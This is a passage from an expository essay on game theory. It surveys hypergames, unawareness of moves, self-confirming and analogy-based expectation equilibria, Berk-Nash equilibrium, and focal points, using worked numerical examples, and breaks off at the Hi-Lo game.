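This is a stag hunt. Romance on both sides is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both, but it isn't an equilibrium in the game that either of them sees. Each does what the other expects, so neither has a reason to reconsider. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) makes the general point that players whose expectations come true have no motivation to update their perceptions, even mistaken ones.

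Suppose the husband learned what his wife really wanted and brought home roses, while she still held her old view. She would hold back, but his behaviour would surprise her and might make her reconsider. Theorists differ on whether to call this outcome an equilibrium. The definition that Sasaki and colleagues use allows it, because each player's action belongs to some equilibrium of the game that player sees. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) gives a stricter definition, in which the whole outcome must be an equilibrium in every player's game. Only the stricter definition describes a fixed point, because the looser one allows outcomes that surprise a player and so give her a reason to change her view.

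The couple's mistake keeps them from seeing a good equilibrium, but holding back would be an equilibrium even if they understood each other perfectly. Any outcome that meets the stricter definition would also be an equilibrium under perfect understanding, as long as the players know their own actions and preferences. A player needs to know only these to tell whether an action is a best response to what the other does.

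Players who don't know all of their own actions can settle on play that isn't an equilibrium of the real game. Trencsenyi and colleagues describe a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know about scissors. Suppose neither does. Paper beats rock and draws with itself, so both always play paper and draw, as they expected. Either could win with scissors, so this is stable only because neither knows about it. If one discovers scissors, he wins the next round, and the other then learns about it too.

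Bennett's best-known example is the fall of France in 1940. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) describes his reconstruction, in which the French High Command saw a choice between reinforcing the Maginot Line and reinforcing the north. The main German attack came through the Ardennes, between the two.

### Unaware, uncertain and unable

Someone who is *unaware* of a possibility doesn't conceive of it at all, which is different from giving it probability zero. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) shows the difference with an example. Ann has to choose policy 0 or policy 1. The right choice depends on whether the world is in state 0 or state 1, which only an expert can see. The wrong policy lowers Ann's and the expert's payoffs by 1 each, and giving a false recommendation lowers the expert's payoff by another 10.

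Suppose Ann is certain that the world is in state 0, and the expert recommends policy 1. If she has thought of state 1 and given it a probability of zero, she can explain the recommendation only by concluding that the world is in state 1 after all, so she chooses policy 1. If she has never conceived of state 1, she can't draw this conclusion. It seems to her that the expert has paid 10 to tell a pointless lie, and Ann stays with policy 0. She might also invent another explanation, such as a state in which the expert's interests are opposed to hers.

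Being unaware of an action also differs from being unable to take it. In another of their examples, Ann and Bob want to go to a concert together. If they both go to Bach, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If they both go to Stravinsky, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3. If one goes to each, both get 0. There is also a Mozart concert, which Bob likes so much that he would go with or without Ann. If they both go to Mozart, Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 6.

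Suppose the Mozart concert is out of town and Bob can get there only in Ann's car. If she doesn't lend it to him, he can work out that she is hoping for more than 2 and must be going to hear Bach, so he goes there too. Now suppose the Mozart concert is in town, but Bob hasn't heard of it and Ann doesn't mention it. He learns nothing from her silence because he doesn't know there was anything to mention, so he might go to either of the other concerts. Bob can't go to the Mozart concert in either case, but he can predict what Ann will do only if he knows about the concert.

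If buyers know that a seller could prove the quality of his goods, they take his silence as a bad sign, so every seller who can prove good quality will do so. In *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper find that this argument can fail when buyers are unaware of some of what a seller might disclose.

### A family of game trees

A *game tree* shows the moves of a game in order, with a branch for each action. Theorists represent unawareness with a family of trees. The largest contains every possible move, and the others leave some out. At each turn, the player's view of the game lies in one of these trees, and she reasons as if that tree were complete. A tree can also represent what one player thinks another sees.

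Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, give an example. Ann can stop, which gives both players 1, or pass the move to Bob. Bob then has a good reply, which gives Ann 2 and Bob 3, and a bad reply, which gives Ann 0 and Bob 2. If both know all this, Ann can pass and Bob can give the good reply. If Ann doesn't know that the good reply exists, she stops.

Ann may also stop when both of them know about every move. Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that Bob is unaware of the good reply. If he always gives that reply when he knows about it, passing is worth 2(1 − p) to her, so she should pass if p is below 1/2 and stop if it is above. At p = 0.6, passing is worth 0.8, so she stops and both get 1.

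Halpern and Rêgo define a *generalized Nash equilibrium* for such games. It specifies a strategy for each player in every game the player might believe is the real one, and each strategy must be a best response within that game. In effect, Ann is two different players, one who knows about the good reply and one who doesn't, because the second can't plan for becoming the first. This also explains why an equilibrium always exists. Halpern and Rêgo join all the games into one large ordinary game, where a chance move at the start decides which one is played, and each equilibrium of the large game corresponds to a generalized equilibrium of the original.

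The economist Yossi Feinberg instead writes out what each player is aware of, what she is aware that the other is aware of, and so on. Heifetz and colleagues object that this requires infinitely many copies of the game tree, even for an ordinary game. In their own model, as with Harsanyi's types, a player's position already determines what she thinks the others see.

Heifetz and colleagues also chose not to use equilibrium. Becoming aware of a new possibility is always a surprise, and they doubted that players whose view of the game had just broken down would already have a convention for playing the rest of it. Instead, they used a form of rationalizability in which players try to explain each other's past moves as rational for as long as they can, as Bob did when Ann kept her car.

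### A view that rational play destroys

Schipper later reintroduced equilibrium by considering what happens when the same players meet again. In his first example, Ann can do a job herself or delegate it to Bob. Bob can handle the job in three ways, but Ann knows about only two. Both look better to her than doing the job herself, so she delegates. Bob then chooses the third way, which he prefers to the other two and which gives him a payoff of 10 and Ann nothing.

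The solution concepts that other theorists had proposed for games with unawareness, including generalized Nash equilibrium, all predict this outcome. Schipper thinks it makes no sense to call it an equilibrium, because it can happen only once. Both players acted rationally, but their play made Ann aware of the third way, so next time she will do the job herself.

Schipper distinguishes learning, in which a player rules out possibilities, from discovery, in which she adds a possibility she hadn't thought of.

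### The discovery process

Let Γ be a game with unawareness, including each player's view of it, and let s be the players' strategies. When a player observes a new move, it becomes part of that player's view. The resulting game, called the *discovered version* of Γ, has the same moves and payoffs, but some players start with a richer view.

A *discovery process* is a Markov process, meaning a system in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Here each state is a whole game, and the transitions follow this rule:

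τ(Γ′ | Γ, s) = 1 if Γ′ is the discovered version of Γ after play s, and 0 otherwise.

The process also needs a rule f that specifies how the players act in each game. The theorist supplies this rule, because players could plan for the whole process only if they already knew everything there was to discover. The process involves chance if f allows more than one strategy in a game.

A *self-confirming game* is an absorbing state of this process, meaning a state that the process never leaves:

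τ(Γ | Γ, f) = 1.

In the example, Ann learns about the third way in her original game, so she moves to a second game in which she knows about it. There she does the job herself and discovers nothing more, so the second game is self-confirming.

Every discovery process reaches a self-confirming game if the number of moves is finite. The players can then hold only finitely many views, so there are only finitely many possible games. The process can't return to an earlier game, because some player would have to become unaware of something again, and players never forget a move they have discovered. It must therefore eventually run out of new games.

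Best responses have no such direction, so Holmes and Moriarty can cycle through the same four cells of the payoff table forever. Because both men know every move, their game is self-confirming from the start, but their behaviour may never settle.

Schipper also wants the players to act sensibly along the way, so he allows only rationalizable strategies in each game. Heifetz and colleagues had proved that every finite game with unawareness has rationalizable strategies, so sensible play always leads to a self-confirming game.

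### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Schipper uses *self-confirming equilibrium* to examine whether players' behaviour is stable once their views have stopped changing. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the concept under that name in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each player does what is best given her beliefs, and nothing she observes contradicts them. Schipper adds the condition that nobody's awareness changes during play.

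This requires less than Nash equilibrium, because a player can be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. Suppose Ann and Bob both know every move in Halpern and Rêgo's game. Ann stops because she thinks Bob would give the bad reply, when he would give the good one. She never finds out, because Bob never gets to move. Their strategies aren't a Nash equilibrium, since Ann would get 2 instead of 1 by passing.

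Schipper rules out this particular mistake by requiring the equilibrium strategies to be rationalizable as well. Because Bob prefers 3 to 2, Ann can work out that he would give the good reply.

Ann's original delegation game has no self-confirming equilibrium, because rational play always changes what she is aware of. Schipper's main theorem is that every finite game with unawareness still has a process of rationalizable play that leads to a self-confirming game, and that this game has a self-confirming equilibrium in rationalizable strategies.

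The proof starts from a self-confirming game, in which no rationalizable play would reveal anything new. If players are limited to rationalizable strategies, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium among them. No player could do better with any other strategy, because a best response to rationalizable play is also rationalizable. So this is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, and since nobody discovers anything, it is also self-confirming. The proof doesn't explain how the players' beliefs about each other's behaviour reach this equilibrium, which Schipper leaves to theories of learning.

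### Coming to rest with different views

In Schipper's second example, Bob still has a third way of doing the job that Ann doesn't know about, but Ann also has a follow-up move that Bob doesn't know about. If she delegates and Bob does the job in one particular ordinary way, her follow-up gives them both their best result.

Bob can't see the point of the ordinary way, so he takes the third way. Ann discovers that way, but Bob discovers nothing, because Ann never had a chance to use her follow-up. Next time Ann does the job herself, and their views stop changing.

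| Ann is unaware of | Bob is unaware of | What rational play does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's third way | Ann's follow-up | Ann discovers the third way |
| Nothing | Ann's follow-up | Nothing changes, and Ann works alone |
| Bob's third way | Nothing | Nothing changes, and both get their best result |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing changes |

The last three games are all self-confirming under rational play, but rational play starting from the first game leads only to the second. If Bob had irrationally chosen the ordinary way at the start, he would have discovered Ann's follow-up, and both would have been better off from then on.

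The players can settle into stable behaviour without ever sharing a description of the game. Ann knows every move and knows that Bob is unaware of one, while Bob thinks he knows them all. She would like to tell him about her follow-up, but the game has no move for telling him. Schipper points out that in other games nobody would want to speak up, for example because the missing action is never worth taking. In another example, neither player's view changes, but one believes that the other's is changing.

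### Patience, teaching and suspicion

Schipper assumes that players care only about the present round. In the first example, Bob might behave differently if he also cared about later rounds. Suppose an ordinary way of doing the job gives him 6, and he gets nothing when Ann does it herself. If he takes the third way at once, he gets 10 and Ann never delegates again. If he knows they will meet ten times, he does better to take 6 in each of the first nine rounds and 10 in the last, for a total of 64. Ann's mistaken view then lasts for nine rounds because Bob chooses not to correct it. With no known last round, it might last indefinitely.

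Patient players may also teach each other. Schipper shows this by treating two rounds as a single longer game, in which players do look ahead. Ann and Bob again want to go out together but prefer different places. Ann can also stay at home, which gives her 2, but Bob doesn't know that she has this option. She stays at home in the first round so that he finds out. When she goes out in the second round, Bob knows she could have stayed at home, so he can infer that she expects more than 2 and is therefore going to the place she prefers. He meets her there.

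The basic theory also leaves out an agent's suspicion that it might be missing something. In another of Schipper's examples, Ann and Bob always receive the same payoff. Bob can end the game at once for 4 each, or continue and choose among three actions. As he sees it, one action gives a certain 3, and the other two give 5 or 0, depending on what Ann does. The action that seems to give 3 can lead to a further move by Ann that he doesn't know about. Because he can get 4 by ending the game, he never tries this action and never discovers her move.

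If Bob suspects that there is something he hasn't thought of, Schipper can add an imaginary move to Bob's view of the game, with a payoff equal to Bob's guess of its worth. If the guess is high enough, Bob tries the action that leads to it and discovers the real move. In Schipper's example, he goes on choosing that action afterwards. Halpern and Rêgo use similar "virtual moves", and compare them to how a chess program looks a few moves ahead and then scores the position. A suspicion can persist in a self-confirming equilibrium only if the player decides not to investigate it. That decision depends on the player's guess, and Schipper offers no theory of how a player should value something she can't describe.

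He also assumes that players who discover an outcome know what it is worth to them by the end of the round. He admits that this isn't always realistic. For example, Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays without immediately understanding the harm they could do.

The argument that views must stop changing depends most heavily on the assumption that awareness only grows. Schipper notes that in Mamoru Kaneko and Jeffrey Kline's theory of how players form their views, players can forget features of a game that they rarely meet. A player could then discover a move, stop seeing it, forget it and discover it again. False beliefs cause a similar problem. Schipper's players can overlook moves that exist, but they can't hold false beliefs. The husband has false beliefs about his wife's wishes, and he might decide after one good evening that she is romantic, then change his mind after a bad one.

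## When agents sort situations into different categories

Agents who know every possible move still have to predict each other in situations that never repeat exactly. Ann has to decide which of Bob's past choices help predict his next one, so she sorts situations into classes and expects him to behave similarly within each class. Her sorting affects what she does, which affects how Bob behaves, and she bases her sorting on his behaviour.

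### Expecting the average

Jehiel, in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, surveys a theory of such agents that he introduced in 2005. Each agent has an *analogy partition*, which divides all situations into classes. For each class, Ann knows only how often Bob takes each action on average, and she best responds as if he behaved in that average way in every situation in the class. In an *analogy-based expectation equilibrium*, both agents do this and the averages are correct. If situation ω arises with probability p(ω) and Bob then joins with probability σ(ω), Ann's expectation for a class α is

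β(α) = Σ p(ω) σ(ω) / Σ p(ω)

where both sums run over the situations in α. If every situation has a class of its own, the averages are exact and the result is an ordinary equilibrium.

Suppose half of Ann and Bob's encounters are stag hunts and half are prisoner's dilemmas, in which both always work alone. If they tell the two apart, they can hunt together in every stag hunt. If Ann puts both into one class, "work with Bob", she expects him to join at most half the time. She needs to expect at least 3/4 to join him, so she works alone in the stag hunts too, and so does Bob if he sorts as she does. With this sorting, they could hunt together only if at least three quarters of their encounters were stag hunts.

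Working alone is an equilibrium of the real stag hunt, but an example of Jehiel's shows that pooling can also lead to behaviour that isn't an equilibrium of any game the agents play. The payoffs from the game of chicken fit this example. Sometimes two drivers approach a narrow stretch from opposite ends, so moving means pressing on and staying put means giving way. Equally often they have already met in the middle, so moving means reversing to give way and staying put means pressing on. In both situations, each driver gets 6 if both give way and 0 if neither does. If only one gives way, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7.

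Suppose both drivers always give way. A driver who pools the two situations knows only that the other car moves half the time, so he always thinks there is an even chance the other driver will give way. Giving way then seems worth 4 on average and pressing on 3.5, so he gives way. Each driver gets 6, although either could get 7 by pressing on. Their mistake leaves both better off than Aumann's chance device, which gave them 5 each.

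Pooling can also help players coordinate in the electronic mail game. Jehiel mentions that he and Frédéric Koessler found more possible outcomes in that game when players pool all situations that have the same payoffs, however many messages have arrived. With the stag hunt's payoffs and a channel that loses one message in a hundred, suppose Ann joins whenever there is a stag, and Bob joins whenever he has heard from her. Bob then joins 99 percent of the time when there is a stag. If that average is all Ann knows, she values joining at 3.96 even when she has had no reply. Bob knows that she always joins when there is a stag, so he is right to join as soon as her message arrives. The argument that kept them both at home no longer applies, because it depends on Ann treating the case without a reply separately.

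According to Jehiel, agents might pool situations because their records already combine them, because some features are more noticeable than others, or because simplifying may help them learn faster. He defends Ann's inference from "Bob joins half the time in this class" to "Bob joins half the time in each of these situations" as the simplest theory that fits what she knows. Jehiel mainly has in mind large populations in which each person plays once and relies on statistics about earlier players. The theory seems less convincing for two regular partners, since a driver who met the same opponent every day would soon notice that the other always gave way.

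Categories also bring back a difficulty with types. If Ann's type includes how she sorts Bob's types, and his includes how he sorts hers, in general no universal type space exists, because by Cantor's theorem there are more ways to sort the types than there are types. Jehiel doesn't think this matters in applications, where the situation suggests which types to consider.

### Letting behaviour choose the categories

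In *Endogenous Clustering and Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium*, Jehiel and Weber (2025) let agents choose their own classes. Each agent can remember at most K classes. She sees how often people in the other role took each action in each game, and groups the games so that the class averages predict these frequencies as closely as possible. One measure of the error is the squared distance between the behaviour in a game and the average of its class, averaged over all games.

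Finding the best grouping can take too much computation to be practical, so Jehiel and Weber also consider a weaker condition, that no game is closer to another class's average than to its own. *K-means clustering*, a standard machine learning method, finds such groupings. It starts with K representative points, assigns each item to the nearest one, replaces each point with the average of its items, and repeats until the points stop changing.

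In ordinary clustering, the data stay the same while the method sorts them. Here the agents respond to the class averages, and their responses become the data for the next sorting. A *clustered* analogy-based expectation equilibrium is a fixed point of this loop: the strategies are an equilibrium given the classes, and the classes fit the behaviour those strategies produce.

Such a fixed point need not exist, as Jehiel and Weber show with three versions of matching pennies. Suppose Ann and Bob play each version equally often. Bob gets 1 if the coins differ. Ann gets 1 if both coins show tails. If both show heads, she gets 1.5 in the low game, 2 in the middle game and 2.5 in the high game. She should therefore show heads if she thinks Bob's chance of showing heads is above 40 percent in the low game, 33 percent in the middle game or 29 percent in the high game. Bob tells all three games apart,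 but Ann sorts them into only two classes.

Suppose she puts the low and middle games in the same category. If she expected heads more than 40 percent of the time, she would show heads in both games. Bob would then show tails in both, so her expectation would be too high. If she expected heads less than 40 percent of the time, she would always show tails in the low game. Bob would then always show heads there, which would bring the average for the two games to at least 50 percent, so her expectation would be too low. She must therefore expect heads exactly 40 percent of the time. She is then willing to mix heads and tails in the low game but always shows heads in the middle game, where Bob therefore always shows tails. For the average to be 40 percent, he must show heads 80 percent of the time in the low game.

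In the high game, which has a class to itself, Bob shows heads 29 percent of the time. The middle game, where he never does, is now closer to the high game's 29 percent than to its own class's 40 percent. At the next sorting, Ann moves it. The same calculation for each possible sorting gives this table:

| Ann puts together | Bob shows heads in the low game | In the middle game | In the high game | What Ann then moves |
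|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and middle | 80% | 0% | 29% | The middle game, to join the high game |
| Middle and high | 40% | 67% | 0% | The middle game, to join the low game |
| Low and high | 80% | 33% | 0% | The high game, to join the middle game |

The middle game keeps switching between categories forever. Jehiel and Weber prove that no sorting is stable for any three different versions of the game in which matching on heads gives Ann a payoff between 1 and 3.

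### People who sort the same record differently

Holmes and Moriarty had no fixed point until they could choose between stations at random. Jehiel and Weber similarly allow a distribution over sortings. They prove that with finitely many games and actions, there is always an equilibrium with such a distribution, in which every sorting that anyone uses fits the overall behaviour as well as any other. Like Nash's proof, theirs uses Kakutani's theorem. Its convexity condition holds because any mixture of sortings that tie for best is also acceptable.

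The distribution can be read as the shares of a population that sort the games in each way. In one solution for the three games, half the people in Ann's role group the middle game with the low one, and half group it with the high one. People in Bob's role show heads 42.5 percent of the time in the low game, 34.5 percent in the middle game and 26.5 percent in the high game. The middle figure is halfway between the other two, so both sortings predict equally well.

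People who pool the low and middle games expect Bob to show heads 38.5 percent of the time in both. They show tails in the low game, heads in the middle game and tails in the high game. People who pool the middle and high games expect Bob to show heads 30.5 percent of the time in both, and they make the opposite choice in every game. Half the people in Ann's role therefore show heads in each game, and nobody in Bob's role has a reason to change. The two groups have the same data and the same memory but different beliefs about Bob, and nobody in either group could sort the data better.

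Jehiel and Weber apply this to employers who decide whether to check on workers. Some workers always slack, some always work hard, and a minority work hard only if they think a check is likely enough. Employers can see which type each worker is, but they sort workers into only two categories. An employer who puts the minority with the slackers checks on them. If all employers did so, the minority would work hard and belong with the hard workers. If all employers put the minority with the hard workers, nobody would check on them, and they would slack.

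In equilibrium, some employers group the minority with the slackers and others group them with the hard workers, in proportions that make the minority indifferent between working hard and slacking. Suppose 40 percent of workers always slack, 40 percent always work hard and 20 percent are in the minority, and an employer checks if he thinks the chance of slacking is at least 60 percent. The minority slack half the time. Employers who group them with the slackers think they slack 83 percent of the time, and those who group them with the hard workers think they slack 17 percent of the time.

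Jehiel and Weber suggest that this may help explain why opposed beliefs about a minority group, and different treatment of it, can persist in one society. The model is very simple, and the disagreement depends on employers having too few categories. With a third, every employer would know how the minority really behaves.

### Categories that hold and categories that break

Jehiel and Weber call categories *self-repelling* if using them produces behaviour that no longer fits them, as in the three games and the employers' case. They call categories *self-attractive* if the resulting behaviour does fit them. Which kind arises depends largely on how agents respond to each other. Actions are *strategic complements* if each agent wants to do more when the other does more, and *strategic substitutes* if each wants to do less.

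Two firms that meet in many markets illustrate both. Let k measure how strongly their products compete in a market, and suppose k is spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 across the markets. If the firms choose quantities, each firm's best quantity is 10 minus k times the quantity it expects from its rival. If they choose prices, each firm's best price is 10 plus k times the price it expects from its rival. Both firms call a market "weak" if k is below 0.4 and "strong" if k is above it. The last two columns show what a firm does in a market on the border, where k is 0.4.

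| The firms choose | Rival's average in weak markets | Rival's average in strong markets | At the border, if called weak | At the border, if called strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities (substitutes) | 8.33 | 6.25 | 6.67 | 7.5 |
| Prices (complements) | 12.5 | 25 | 15 | 20 |

When the firms choose quantities and call a border market weak, each expects its rival to produce a large quantity and so produces less itself. The resulting quantity, 6.67, is closer to the average for strong markets, so the market seems to belong in that category instead. Calling it strong has the opposite effect, so it again seems to be in the wrong category. When the firms choose prices instead, a firm that calls the market strong expects a high price and charges one, which makes the market look more like the other strong markets than it otherwise would.

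Jehiel and Weber prove both results for a family of games with linear responses. With substitutes, no division into intervals shared by both players is stable, except in one special case. With complements, there is a stable division with each border halfway between the average strengths of the two classes beside it, and it remains stable if all the borders move slightly. This result uses the weaker condition on sorting. If the players respond strongly enough to each other, the halfway division may no longer be the best possible grouping.

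### The stronger the wish to match, the more categories survive

Agents who want to coordinate usually face complements, and Jehiel and Weber's version of Keynes's beauty contest shows how far self-attraction can go. Two players both see a number θ, such as the true value of a share. Each then picks a number of their own, which should be close both to θ and to the other's pick. If one player picks a and the other picks b, the first gets

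−(1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(a − b)²

where r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching the other player. The best response is (1 − r)θ plus r times the pick one expects from the other. In the only Nash equilibrium, both pick θ, however large r is.

Now suppose both players sort the values of θ into the same classes. If m is the average value in a class, each expects the other to pick m on average there, and so picks

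(1 − r)θ + rm

As r grows, the picks within each class move closer to m and further from the other classes, so the behaviour fits the classes better.

Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the players divide the values into low and high at 20. The averages are then 10 and 60. If they don't care about matching, they pick 21 when θ is 21, which is closer to 10, so 21 belongs with the low values. If r is 0.5, they pick 40.5, which is closer to 60, so 21 stays with the high values. The same calculation shows which dividing points can last:

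| Weight on matching the other player | Dividing points that sustain themselves |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only 50 |
| 0.2 | 37.5 to 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 to 83.3 |
| 0.5 or more | Any |

Jehiel and Weber prove that a sorting that sustains itself at one value of r also sustains itself at every higher value, and that any sorting into classes with different averages sustains itself once r is close enough to 1. The classes needn't be intervals. For example, the players could put values from 0 to 20 and from 60 to 100 in one class, and values from 20 to 60 in the other. The class averages are then about 57 and 40, and once r is above about 0.85, no value fits better in the other class.

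Two societies could therefore face the same facts, sort them differently and behave differently, and each would find its own categories confirmed. When r is close to 1, each player's pick is nearly a best response to what the other player really does, so a perfectly rational newcomer would have little reason to behave differently from everyone else. Jehiel and Weber contrast this with global games, where a little private noise leaves only one equilibrium. In their own model, players have no private information, and the many equilibria come entirely from the categories.

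This result seems important for coordination because agents who want to agree can't rely on the facts to decide which categories to use. But it assumes that both players already sort situations the same way. Two strangers would still have to arrive at a shared way of sorting, perhaps because some feature stands out to both.

The result also depends on the limit on the number of classes. Jehiel and Weber mention an alternative by Jehiel and Mohlin, in which agents choose classes by balancing the error from grouping different games together against the error from having few observations in each class. When every game arises with some probability, as here, this approach puts each game in its own class, and agents play the Nash equilibrium again. So the many equilibria are most plausible when limited memory, rather than a shortage of data, keeps people from using more classes.

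### Beliefs that fit the data best

Someone might also pool situations because she wrongly believes that they are alike. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a general theory of agents who consider only a limited set of models of the world, perhaps none of them true. They allow each player some private information, but the definition is easier to follow without it. Let Q(y | x) be the true probability of result y after a player's action x, given how everyone behaves, and let Q_θ(y | x) be the probability according to her model θ. If she takes action x with probability σ(x), the distance between the model and the truth is

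K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) Σᵧ Q(y | x) ln [Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x)]

K is a weighted form of the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard statistical measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, each player does what is best given her beliefs, and she believes only in models that minimize K.

The measure K comes from how a Bayesian learns. If one model's K exceeds another's by d, then after t observations the odds of the first model relative to the second have shrunk by a factor of about e^(td). The probability the learner assigns to every model except those closest to the truth eventually goes to zero, even if the closest models are also wrong. K weights each action by how often the player takes it, so the model that fits best depends on what she does.

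One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples has only one agent, a seller with no costs who can charge 2 or 10. On average she sells 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, so her average revenue is 68 at the lower price and 20 at the higher one. She believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, are both outside these ranges.

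If she always charges 2, the best-fitting model has a = 40 and b = 3. It predicts sales of 10 units at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so she should raise her price. If she always charges 10, every model that fits predicts a revenue of at least 53 at a price of 2, so she should lower it. Neither price is stable, as with the choices Holmes and Moriarty face, even though she has no opponent. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 in 35 cases out of 36 and 10 in the other. The best-fitting model then has a = 40 and b = 10/3, and it predicts the same revenue at both prices.

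Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium. When the true model is among those a player considers, that equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if the data are enough to identify the true model, and a self-confirming equilibrium if they are not.

Analogy classes are another special case. Suppose Ann sees what Bob does in every situation but considers only models in which he behaves the same way throughout each class. The best-fitting model then gives his average behavior in each class. Esponda and Pouzo prove that the Berk-Nash equilibria in this case are exactly the analogy-based expectation equilibria.

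The two theories predict the same behaviour here for different reasons. Keeping separate records will correct Ann's mistake if she pools situations because her records do, but not if she is convinced that the situations are alike. Jehiel mainly criticises Esponda and Pouzo's approach for taking each player's set of models as given, without explaining how that set depends on the situation. Clustering offers a partial explanation, since it derives the classes from behaviour, but it still takes the number of classes as given.

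### An experiment with pooled records

Jehiel describes an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 2011. Participants played two games equally often. Some saw figures on the past choices of people in the other role that combined the two games, and others saw separate figures for each game. Behaviour in both conditions was close to what the theory of analogy classes predicts. This suggests that combined figures were enough to produce the mistake, at least in a simple setting.

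Other participants received the raw data. When the data were hard to process, some seemed to fall back on simple statistics, such as the average across both games, although nobody had combined the games for them.

The experiment used only two games, so people could only group them together or keep them apart. It couldn't test which sorting people choose when several are possible, which is the subject of Jehiel and Weber's theory. Their theorems about which categories sustain themselves assume that agents sort by prediction error. The theorems don't establish whether people sort this way, rather than by what is at stake for them or by how a situation looks.

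## Choosing the same description without communicating

Suppose Ann and Bob have arranged to meet in New York tomorrow but forgot to agree on a place or time, and neither can reach the other. Any place and time will do if both choose the same ones, so there are thousands of equilibria, all with the same payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling put this problem to people in New Haven, Connecticut, and reported their answers in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling called such an option a *focal point*, which people can converge on without communicating because it stands out to all of them.

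A focal point need not be anyone's favourite. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked two groups of about 90 people the same questions. One group could answer however they liked, while people in the other earned money by giving the same answer as an unknown partner.

| Question | Most common answer when matching | Share when choosing freely | Share when trying to match |
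|---|---|---|---|
| Name a day of the year | 25 December | 6% | 44% |
| Name a flower | Rose | 35% | 67% |
| Heads or tails | Heads | 76% | 87% |

Two people who each name a day at random will match once in 365 tries. In the second group, Christmas Day alone would produce a match about one time in five. People who chose freely had no reason to think of Christmas, and some may have written down a birthday.

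### A difference of ten cents

Schelling thought that a focal point could also settle games in which each player prefers a different equilibrium. In one of his questions, one player would get $3 and the other $2 if both called heads, with the amounts reversed if both called tails. Sixteen of the 22 people in the first role chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 in the second, though the money was imaginary.

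Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tried something similar with real money in 2008. Two players each chose X or Y and got nothing unless they matched. In the unequal versions, matching on X gave the first player the smaller amount and the second player the larger, and matching on Y did the reverse.

| Payoffs for matching | First players choosing X | Second players choosing X | Chance of a match |
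|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to make people match less often than if they had tossed coins. When the larger payoff was $5.10, most people chose the letter that was better for their partner. When it was $6, most chose the letter that was better for themselves.

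Crawford and his colleagues explain this reversal with level-k reasoning. Suppose a level-0 player leans slightly towards the letter that pays him more, choosing it 52 percent of the time. A level-1 player who gives way to this partner expects 0.52 × $5 = $2.60. If she insists on her own letter, she expects 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45, so she gives way. If her partner is also at level 1, he gives way too, and they choose different letters. When the larger payoff is $6, a level-1 player expects $2.88 from insisting, so both insist and again choose different letters. In this account, labels matter only when the payoffs are exactly equal.

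That seems too strong, because the letters X and Y are weak labels. In later experiments, Andrea Isoni and others found that better cues, such as which objects lie closer to which player, still help players coordinate when their interests conflict, though less than when their interests coincide.

### What the other has noticed

In the early 1990s, the economist Michael Bacharach developed *variable frame theory* to explain what makes an option stand out. In this theory, a player can choose an option only under a description she has in mind. Someone looking at ten wooden blocks can decide to take a block, but she can't decide to take the one with the wavy grain until she has noticed the grain. Her *frame* is the set of features she uses to describe her options to herself. A player whose frame lacks a feature is unaware of it in the same sense that a player who has never heard of the Mozart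 concert is unaware of the concert.

Suppose Ann and Bob win a prize if they take the same block, and Ann has noticed that exactly one of the ten has a wavy grain. Let v be the chance that Bob has noticed it too. If he has, suppose he takes it. If he hasn't, he takes a block at random and hits the wavy one a tenth of the time. Taking the wavy block therefore gives Ann a chance of

v + (1 − v)/10

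and taking a block at random gives her 1/10. Even if v is only 0.3, the wavy block gives her a 37 percent chance. She should take it however unlikely Bob is to have noticed, because she has nothing better to try.

Now suppose that the blocks are also coloured, and that m of them are red. The rest are yellow, including the wavy one. Everyone sees colours, so a Bob who has missed the grain will take a red block if there are fewer red than yellow ones. If people who notice the grain all take the wavy block, each of them matches with probability v. If they ignore the grain and take a red block like everyone else, they match with probability 1/m. The wavy block is the better choice when

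v > 1/m

With two red blocks, Ann should choose the wavy block only if she thinks it more likely than not that Bob has noticed the grain. With four, a chance above 1/4 is enough. If there is only one red block, she should choose that, because it is just as rare as the wavy one and nobody can miss it.

Bacharach and Michele Bernasconi tested the theory in 1997 by showing people pictures of assorted objects and asking them to try to match a partner's choice. They varied how many objects there were of each kind and how easily people could spot the odd one. The results broadly supported the theory. People favoured the rarer kind when the difference was easy to see, and they were less likely to choose an odd object that a partner might miss. A precise test is harder because v is a belief about someone else's attention, and the theory doesn't specify its value.

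The condition v > 1/m also leaves open which block people who notice the grain will take. Suppose v is 0.4 and there are four red blocks. Ann does best to take the wavy block if the others who notice the grain take it, but if they all take red blocks, she does best to take a red one too. Both habits are equilibria. The wavy block gives everyone who notices it a better chance, but the argument so far about best responses doesn't show that they will choose it.

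### The obvious choice that best responses don't recommend

The *Hi-Lo game* isolates this step. Two players each choose high or low. They get 10 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing otherwise. Almost everyone thinks both should choose high.

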